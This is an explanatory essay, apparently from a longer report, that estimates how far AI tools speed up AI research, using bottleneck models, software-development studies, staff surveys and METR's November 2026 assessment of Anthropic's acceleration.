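| Share of people's current tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25× |
| 25% | 4× |
| 50% | 9× |
| 90% | 225× |

Very large gains require machines that do most of the work and are also much better at it. Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks and take over the rest, but are no better, relative to people, at the new tasks than at their current ones. Research would again speed up by a factor of 2.25.

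Jones's model therefore implies that the value of more capable AI depends mainly on what it still cannot do. An AI that is already superhuman at coding adds little by getting better at coding if people still have to choose the experiments. The gains should be largest in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and smaller in fields such as drug development, which need many physical experiments. In practice, though, improvements that look narrow may also remove bottlenecks, because a more reliable coding model may take over tasks that previously needed a person to check every step.

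These limits apply to the immediate speed-up from a given budget. The model also assumes that doubling every input doubles the rate of progress, so it leaves out the duplication effect, which would make the speed-up smaller.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The limits also depend heavily on σ. If machines account for one-third of spending, making them infinitely productive at their current tasks speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 when σ is 0, 2.25 when it is 0.5 and 3.4 when it is two-thirds.

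Benjamin Jones bases his choice of 0.5 partly on an earlier study with Ahmadpoor, which estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found σ below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. However, they studied how team members' contributions combine, and machines may combine with people differently.

He also gives an example from computing. His computer takes a minute to run a large statistical regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point, noting that people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

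Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) develop the argument for the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. They use a σ of 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the value for individual tasks must be lower, because those estimates also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

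Their other evidence is that computers' share of income in the US private business sector fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that productivity growth in US private business would have been 87 percent lower if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. This supports Benjamin Jones's emphasis on the range of tasks, though the estimate is preliminary and relies on an AI research tool to date when machines took over each task. It also covers the production of goods and services in general. Research could have a higher σ, since a scientist can often choose a different route to the same result.

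### From writing code to releasing software

Software allows a direct test because programmers leave records at each stage of production. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, to avoid having undetected AI users in the comparison group.

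The table combines the effects of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request proposes adding changes to a project, and a release is a version of the project packaged for people to use. The last column gives the elasticity of releases with respect to each measure, which for commits is ln 1.3 / ln 2.8, or about 0.25.

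| Measure | Output with AI tools | Implied elasticity of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× | 0.09 |
| Files changed | 3.9× | 0.19 |
| Commits | 2.8× | 0.25 |
| Pull requests | 2.5× | 0.29 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× | 0.65 |
| Releases | 1.3× | 1 |

A 180 percent rise in coding activity came with a 30 percent rise in releases. The elasticity depends greatly on which measure of coding is used. Applying an elasticity of 0.25 to a rise in lines of code will overestimate the effect on releases, because lines rise much faster than commits.

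Demirer and colleagues report another figure of 0.25, which matches this one only by coincidence. It is an elasticity of substitution, which they estimate from how quickly the gains shrink between stages. It measures how well more code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage, such as reviewing changes or preparing a release.

A σ as low as 0.25 is hard to reconcile with Kwa's analysis. If it also applied to code and other research work, Anthropic's researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 270 times as fast. The two values of σ need not agree, because they describe different choices. But if bottlenecks in research are as strong as those between writing and releasing software, the more likely explanation is that much of the extra code has little value.

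The number of releases may understate the value of the extra work. A release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix. Releases also lag behind code, and their number was still rising gradually months after developers adopted agents. The data cover only public projects, so they exclude software that companies build for their own use, which at an AI company includes most research code. Demirer and colleagues could not measure how agents that work alone affect the number of releases, so the 30 percent includes only code completion and agents that work alongside the developer.

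Other evidence suggests that releases do not understate value by much. Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces and found more new apps, especially on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

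The averages also give a hobbyist who makes one commit a week the same weight as a full-time professional. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers but by 62 percent among the most active quarter. The gain for professional researchers may therefore be closer to 62 percent, although the average for users of Claude Code was 199 percent.

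### What happens when review gets faster too

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025.

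Not all of this was due to AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46. Some of their other methods gave much smaller estimates, partly because almost everyone's output was rising at once.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse, though a change can be badly written or useless without anyone reversing it. He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code achieved or follow it through to finished products, so the number of finished products may have risen much less.

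The company got past the review bottleneck mainly by changing how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, and an AI system reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment.

Suppose a job is 50 percent coding, 20 percent review and 30 percent other work, and σ is 0.5. Under the CES formula, making only coding eight times as fast raises output to 2.18 times its original level. Making coding another four times as fast would raise output to 2.9 times the original level. Making review four times as fast instead would raise it to 3.0 times, even though review took up much less of the original time than coding. This assumes that faster review is equally good. If it misses more errors, people will have to spend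 time fixing them later, which will reduce the gain.

The gain also varied within the company. Adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by 44 percent in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern programming tools, so its age may not explain the difference. Either way, an estimate from a new project could greatly overstate what the same developers would gain on an old one.

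## Converting researcher output into overall progress when computing power is limited

Even researchers who get faster at every part of their job need computing power to find out whether their ideas work. A change to how a language model learns can look good in theory and still make the model worse, so researchers usually test it by training models with and without it. Anthropic says its staff's gains from Mythos Preview do not translate one-for-one into progress, partly because the company has to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them. The chips for those tests are expensive and have other uses, such as final training runs and serving customers, so faster researchers do not automatically get more of them.

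Suppose a team has enough computing power for ten experiments a week, and AI lets it prepare 40 instead of ten. It can still run only ten, but it can now pick the most promising of the 40. How much it gains depends on how well it can predict which ideas are good. The table gives the average value of the experiments the team runs, relative to the average for ideas chosen at random. For this calculation, the value of ideas follows a bell curve whose standard deviation equals its mean. "Partial judgement" means that the team's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values.

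| Ideas prepared per experiment run | No judgement | Partial judgement | Perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0× | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| 10 | 1.0× | 1.9× | 2.8× |
| 40 | 1.0× | 2.2× | 3.3× |

The numbers are only illustrative, but in general the gain is much smaller than the increase in ideas, and further increases help less. With partial judgement, the elasticity is about 0.35 between one and four ideas per experiment, but only 0.12 between four and 40.

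Judgement is also where AI seems to help least so far. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's research staff think AI is still worse than they are at choosing promising directions. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models, although one doubted that this advantage would last long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's records for January to August 2026, which show researchers using agents much more to build and run experiments, but rarely for high-level planning. Experiments per experimenter reached a record in August. The agents or extra computing power could explain this, since researchers got more of both at the same time.

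### Labour and computing power as joint inputs

Models of AI research usually assume that progress depends on both researchers' labour and experimental compute. In Redwood Research's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, four times the labour with the same compute makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast. This formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, to 1. With a lower σ, each further doubling of labour would speed up research by a smaller factor than the one before.

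The CES formula for this case differs slightly from the one for a researcher's own tasks, because she can move hours from coding to planning but cannot turn hours into chips. If compute stays fixed and labour rises by a factor of g, research speeds up by

[w × g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where w is the weight on labour. With a weight of one half, the formula gives these results:

| σ | 4× the labour | 40× the labour | Unlimited labour |
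|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 1.95× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 1.9× | 4.5× | 32× |
| 1 | 2.0× | 6.3× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 2.3× | 15× | no limit |

The row for 0.83 corresponds to an example in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an essay by Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. With that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up progress in AI software by at most about 30-fold.

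For a fourfold gain, σ makes little difference unless it is close to zero. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.58 increases the speed-up only from 1.6 to 2.3. For a 40-fold gain, the same change increases the speed-up from about 2 to 15. The value of σ therefore matters less when converting a gain that researchers report today than when forecasting what much more capable AI would do.

### Estimating σ from what AI companies bought

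To estimate σ for AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how companies responded to changing prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more computing power per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. How much more depends on σ:

log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

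If σ is 2 and the relative wage rises by 10 percent, the company will use 21 percent more computing power per employee. If σ is 0, it will not change that ratio.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimate σ at 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for computing power.

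But the models got bigger too. If an idea has to be tested on a model close to the largest ones, researchers need whole training runs of that size, not just a certain number of calculations. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated another version, in which the input is the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute. Although each calculation had become cheaper, the price of a frontier-sized experiment had risen faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as one would expect if researchers could not do without these experiments. In this version σ is −0.10. The economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, making researchers faster adds nothing to progress unless they can also run more experiments.

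The two estimates differ greatly, and the data are too poor to choose between them. The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. In the frontier version, this keeps the number of possible experiments constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

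The assumption also limits what the frontier regression can detect. The regression holds training compute fixed, and because research compute is assumed to always be a third of that, only the number of staff can vary. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of computing. These companies were growing fast and hiring for many reasons, so an estimate near zero is weak evidence that researchers cannot replace experiments.

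Other problems affect both versions. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method also assumes that companies could freely choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips, although both have often been in short supply.

The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that a shortage of computing power eventually stops progress from speeding up. The frontier estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check.

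Whitfill and Wu do not say which version to believe. The first has better data, but if only the raw amount of computing power mattered, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, and σ changed greatly. Both versions may be partly right, because researchers can test some ideas on small models and others only on large ones.

### Whether better experiments can replace bigger ones

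Overall progress then depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over to a full-sized one, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power that one full-sized experiment would use.

Labour can replace computing power. Suppose, for example, that a full-sized test takes 100 units of computing power, a team has 1,000 units, and one idea in ten works. The team can test ten ideas and expects one success. Now suppose it can first try each idea on a small model using 1 unit, and that this small test passes 80 percent of the good ideas and 20 percent of the bad ones. With the same 1,000 units, the team can screen 37 ideas and run full-sized tests on those that pass, and it expects about three successes. Its researchers have to work faster to get 3.7 times as many ideas ready to test, but the team needs no more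 chips. If the small test doesn't predict full-sized results at all, screening doesn't help, and the team again expects about one success.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments are not very reliable. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab argues that the largest algorithmic advances have needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones, because some new algorithms work well at large scale but not at small scale. A team that screened ideas on small models would discard these algorithms.

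More efficient algorithms do not remove the compute bottleneck in research. Whitfill and Wu point out that these algorithms reduce the computing power needed for research runs and training runs by the same proportion. A company can therefore still run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before.

The same interviews cover several ways to get more out of each experiment: better design, fewer subtle bugs, a better division of computing power between projects, and faster analysis of results. These improvements have the same effect as adding computing power. If AI halved the computing power needed for each useful result, research would speed up by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, under Redwood's weights, on top of any gain from faster researchers. Adding the two gains together would double count if the measured gain from faster researchers already included the value of better experiments, as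 a serial labour gain does. A survey about how much work people get done might not capture that value.

Progress has continued at AI companies even though their computing power per employee has grown enormously, which is an argument against a very low σ. If researchers and computing power were strong complements, one of them should have become an almost absolute bottleneck by now. The argument is weaker for frontier-sized experiments, because the number of them per researcher has not grown in the same way.

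If σ were zero, a company whose staff all slowed to a tenth of their usual speed would leave nine-tenths of its chips idle, assuming staff and chips were in balance beforehand. In practice, the staff would probably make up for their lack of time by running larger and less carefully chosen experiments. If computing power can replace careful thought in this way, careful thought can presumably replace some computing power, though nobody knows how much.

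Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on having both labour and computing power. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They also consider the weight on computing power. If it is about two-thirds, increasing labour alone brings only about a third of the returns from increasing both inputs, and a fourfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.59. They want experiments to settle the matter. For example, a company could randomly assign some teams extra computing power and others extra AI help, then compare what they achieve.

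### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI surveyed 101 of its research staff on what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

If losing 40 percent of the people hurts as much as losing 30 percent of the chips, the chips must have the larger weight. Suppose progress equals headcount^a × compute^b. Both losses are as bad as losing the agents, so

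0.6^a = 0.7^b, which gives a/b = ln 0.7 / ln 0.6 ≈ 0.70

If a and b add up to 1, OpenAI's two medians imply weights of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute, though OpenAI did not publish these weights itself. The labour weight lies between Redwood's 0.55 and the one-third implied by Ho and Whitfill's example. With a labour weight of 0.41, a fourfold gain in researcher output speeds up research by a factor of 1.77, compared with 2.14 using Redwood's weight.

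The answers also imply that losing the agents would slow progress to 0.6^0.41, or 81 percent, of its current rate, so having them makes research about 1.23 times as fast. Having the agents is equivalent to having 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as many staff, which is a parallel labour gain. Both gains are modest for a group whose median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices by October 2026.

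These calculations depend on many assumptions, including that the medians of two separate questions can be treated as one typical person's answers and that staff thought about progress rather than their own workload. A three-month loss also differs from a permanent one, because a team can keep working from existing results for a while after losing computing power, and a team that loses colleagues may not have time to reorganise. Someone who imagines a 40 percent cut may assume that the least productive people would leave, which makes headcount look less valuable than it is. Each respondent was also thinking about one team, while the rest of the company carried on as before.

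It is also unclear whether the 30 percent includes the chips that run the agents. A company might take those chips from experiments. Under Redwood's formula, moving a tenth of the experimental chips to agents would slow research by about 5 percent, which would partly offset the gain in labour.

The assumption that the weights add up to 1 matters most, and the survey determines only their ratio. If λ is 0.5, so that doubling both people and chips makes research only 1.41 times as fast, the weights are about 0.21 and 0.29, and the agents make research only 1.11 times as fast.

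### Four conversions of the same gain

Anthropic converted its staff's fourfold gain into overall progress because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, for example by doubling its pace. It estimated that the current multiplier was below 2, and that reaching 2 through staff gains would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

The company did not publish its elasticity, but one can work it out approximately. Ten times a fourfold gain is 40, so if the elasticity is constant,

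40^elasticity = 2, which gives an elasticity of ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. Anthropic said only "roughly an order of magnitude", so the true factor might be 5 or 20 instead of 10. A factor of 5 would give an elasticity of 0.23 and a speed-up of 1.38, while a factor of 20 would give 0.16 and 1.25.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a 40-fold gain should speed up progress by far more than 2, at least if "gain" means that everyone works that much faster. In his calculation, a fourfold serial gain speeds up algorithmic research by about 2.15. He then assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from using more computing power to train models. Faster research does not affect the second part, so overall progress speeds up by

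2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

For progress to double, the first part has to become 2.5 times as fast, and that takes a serial gain of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

Greenblatt also describes a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario AI 2027. As he understands it, doubling progress in that model takes a gain of about 8x. Kwa, who estimated researchers' gains from Anthropic's code output, puts the figure at around 3.5x. He uses Greenblatt's weights but counts only progress in research and development, leaving out progress from larger training runs.

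The table below takes the gains needed for a doubling from these sources. The elasticities and the results for a fourfold gain are calculated from those gains, except for Greenblatt's fourfold result, which is his own. Each elasticity is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the gain needed.

| Conversion | Gain needed to double progress | Implied elasticity | Progress with a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
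| Anthropic | about 40× | 0.19 | 1.3× |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reports it | about 8× | 0.33 | 1.6× |
| Greenblatt | about 5.3× | 0.42 | 1.75× |
| Kwa, research and development only | about 3.5× | 0.55 | 2.1× |

For a fourfold gain in researcher output, the two estimates of overall progress differ by a factor of only 1.6. The gains needed to double overall progress differ by a factor of more than 11, because a small change in the elasticity greatly changes the gain needed for a given result. The disagreement therefore matters most for deciding when a company reaches a threshold such as doubling. A fourfold gain is about three-quarters of what is needed by Greenblatt's figures, but a tenth by Anthropic's.

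### Why the conversions differ

Anthropic has not published its derivation, so we cannot be certain why its figure is so much higher. But changing the assumptions in Greenblatt's calculation one at a time shows which of them move the result towards 40. All the results in this table are new calculations, not published estimates.

| Change to Greenblatt's calculation | Progress with a fourfold gain | Gain needed to double progress |
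|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76× | 5.3× |
| Labour weight of 0.7 | 2.09× | 3.7× |
| Labour weight of 0.41, from OpenAI's survey | 1.51× | 9.3× |
| Labour weight of 0.3 | 1.34× | 21× |
| Half of progress from algorithms | 1.57× | 7.4× |
| All progress from algorithms | 2.14× | 3.5× |
| λ of 0.5 | 1.31× | 28× |
| λ of 0.5 and half of progress from algorithms | 1.23× | 54× |

**The value of λ.** Greenblatt's exponents add up to 1, which suits a serial gain. For a parallel gain, duplication pushes λ below 1. With λ at 0.5, his formula becomes

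(labour^0.55 × compute^0.45)^0.5 = labour^0.275 × compute^0.225

The labour exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.275, and the gain needed to double progress rises from 5.3 to 28. This is the largest effect of any single change in the table. The value is not extreme, since most estimates from firms and countries are below 0.5.

Anthropic's explanation suggests that it made some such adjustment. It expects that doubling progress would take far more than doubling headcount or productivity, partly because returns to research effort diminish over time. It treats headcount and productivity together, although making researchers faster should duplicate less work than adding researchers. "Over time" may also mean that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the effect β represents. Greenblatt explicitly leaves this effect out because he is estimating the speed-up at a given moment. A company would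 need a larger gain in headcount or productivity to sustain a doubled pace for a year or more.

**The weight on computing power.** As the labour weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the range Greenblatt considers plausible, the gain needed to double progress falls from 21-fold to 3.7-fold. Even someone who accepts his approach therefore cannot be confident in the 5.3-fold figure. He also trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold, which excludes the 40-fold change.

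If σ is below 1, the effective weight on computing power rises as researchers get faster, and the elasticity falls. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, a 40-fold gain speeds up research by a factor of 1.95, almost exactly what Anthropic's statement implies if all progress comes from research. A fourfold gain speeds it up by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.3 under a constant elasticity of 0.19. Both of Anthropic's published statements are consistent with either number, so the elasticity of 0.19 may understate the effect of the gains staff already have.

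Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software accounts for half, even though it counts data, fine-tuning and the programs built around a model as software. Using one half instead of two-thirds is enough on its own to raise the gain needed from 5.3 to 7.4, close to the AI Futures Project's 8. A slightly lower labour weight, of 0.44, would have the same effect, and Greenblatt does not say which difference explains the gap between the two models.

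Algorithmic research's share of overall progress also explains why Kwa requires a gain of only 3.5. He compares that number with Anthropic's threshold, but the threshold is for the overall pace of AI progress, which includes progress from larger training runs. On Greenblatt's assumptions, a gain of 3.5 would double the pace of algorithmic research but make overall progress only 1.67 times as fast.

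Greenblatt's 5.3 refers to a serial labour gain, while Anthropic's 40 refers to "uplift" as its staff understood the term when they answered a survey. If people who report a fourfold gain have become only about 1.55 times as fast, as Greenblatt guesses, his formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.18. He therefore rates the current gain lower than Anthropic does, even though he thinks a given gain speeds up overall progress much more.

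Greenblatt suggests that this could resolve part of the dispute. Perhaps Anthropic means only that it expects progress to double by the time its survey average reaches 40. If survey answers exaggerate the logarithm of the gain by a constant factor, and an answer of 4 means a true serial gain of 1.55 times, then an answer of 40 means a gain of about 3.2 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, that speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.6, which is much closer to 2 than the 5.4 that a true 40-fold serial gain would give.

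Several combinations of these assumptions reproduce Anthropic's estimate of 40, including a λ of 0.5 with slightly more than half of progress coming from algorithms. The estimate is defensible, but so are much lower ones, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic chose a low λ, a high weight on computing power or a loose definition of uplift. Greenblatt wants the company to publish its model or let a third party review it privately. A company that relies on 40 will treat even a tenfold gain as well short of the threshold, although three of the four conversions in the earlier table would turn that gain into more than a doubling of overall progress.

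All these calculations hold experimental compute fixed, which isolates the effect of AI on researchers but does not describe what happens at AI companies. Kwa says their computing power is roughly tripling every year, which raises research effort by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, even if researchers get no faster. He calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years and the gain for researchers reached a factor of 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast. That figure does not account for further progress becoming harder. Computing power was already growing quickly before AI helped much with research, and part of that growth was needed just to keep progress at its old pace. Anthropic's threshold excludes this growth because it counts only the acceleration that comes from AI.

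## Checking the conversion against measured progress at AI companies

If AI has made a company's research faster, the company's models should be improving faster than before. To test a predicted multiplier, one can plot the models' scores on a capabilities index against time, then fit one straight line to the period before AI help became large and another to the period since. The measured multiplier is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. An index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30 gives a multiplier of 2. A bigger training run or a lucky discovery would also steepen the line, so one has to check what else changed before attributing the increase to AI.

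The calculation assumes that a point stands for the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises. The curve is almost flat near the top. On a logistic curve, a typical S-shaped curve, going from 95 to 97 percent takes more than 2.5 times as much extra ability as going from 50 to 55 percent. Once models get nearly everything right, a handful of badly written questions can therefore move the index noticeably. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

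### The bend in Anthropic's scores

Anthropic ran this test on AECI, its own version of the index, for the system card it published with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the company placed the break.

The range is so wide partly because few models came after the break. Suppose the true rate is a steady 15 points a year and three models appear at three-month intervals. If the last one happens to score 3 points above the trend, the fitted slope is 21 points a year and the multiplier is 1.4, even though progress has not accelerated. With five models spread over a full year, the same 3-point deviation in the last model would give a multiplier of only 1.16. An analyst who picks the break after seeing the graph may also favour the date at which the bend looks sharpest. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks,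 since a company that concentrates on coding will climb faster on an index full of coding tests.

Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI. It traced the gains it could identify to human research, and the people involved said that the AI models available at the time, which were weaker than Mythos Preview, had not helped much. Outsiders could not check this because the company kept the details secret. But it is plausible, because a model released in April depends on research from the previous autumn and winter, when heavy users at Anthropic were reporting gains of about 2x rather than 4x.

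Later models strengthened the evidence for the bend. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR read both versions and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative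 than "less than two".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's own assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough test so far. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code, spending on AI agents, and its own analyses of how much AI was helping.

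METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The METR staff on the project disagreed among themselves, though most held this view. They had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on larger training runs.

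The main public evidence is the slope of AECI scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

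The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. With other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also considered whether Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would raise the multiplier because the old rate is the denominator. If the index now rises by 29 points a year, an old rate of 15 gives a multiplier of 1.9, while an old rate of 20 would give 1.45.

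METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training runs were still getting bigger, but their growth had not sped up enough to explain it. This removes the most obvious alternative to AI as an explanation, but a company may also have hired more researchers, given them more chips for experiments, or made a discovery with little help from AI.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits what Anthropic said in April. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though they saw early signs that it soon might.

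METR found no strong evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data. Even if the finding is correct, a shortage of computing power could still slow a company's research without stopping it.

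Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

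### Responses from Anthropic and from critics

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its safety policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement in full.

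Based on the assessment and the wording of that policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI development. In a companion paper published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

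Some readers questioned whether the graph shows a lasting acceleration. As thezvi notes, if one plots only released models, one can argue that scores jumped when Mythos appeared and otherwise rose at the old rate. A jump and a steeper slope are easy to confuse in a short series. Suppose a company releases five models over a year, one every three months. Scores rise at a steady 15 points a year, except that the third model gains an extra 7 points, which later models keep. A line fitted to the five scores rises by 23.4 points a year, so the slope test gives a multiplier of 1.56, even though the company gained about half a year's progress once and then continued at its old pace.

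In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways to see which explanations fit. A jump alone does not fit once the unreleased models are included, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. The redrawn graphs also suggest that there are fewer independent observations than dots. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that they are different versions of the same underlying model.

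This is a good reason to put the current multiplier somewhat below 1.9 if the jump came from something that will not recur, such as a move to a larger class of model. It matters less for measuring how far Anthropic got in a year, since the jump is also progress.

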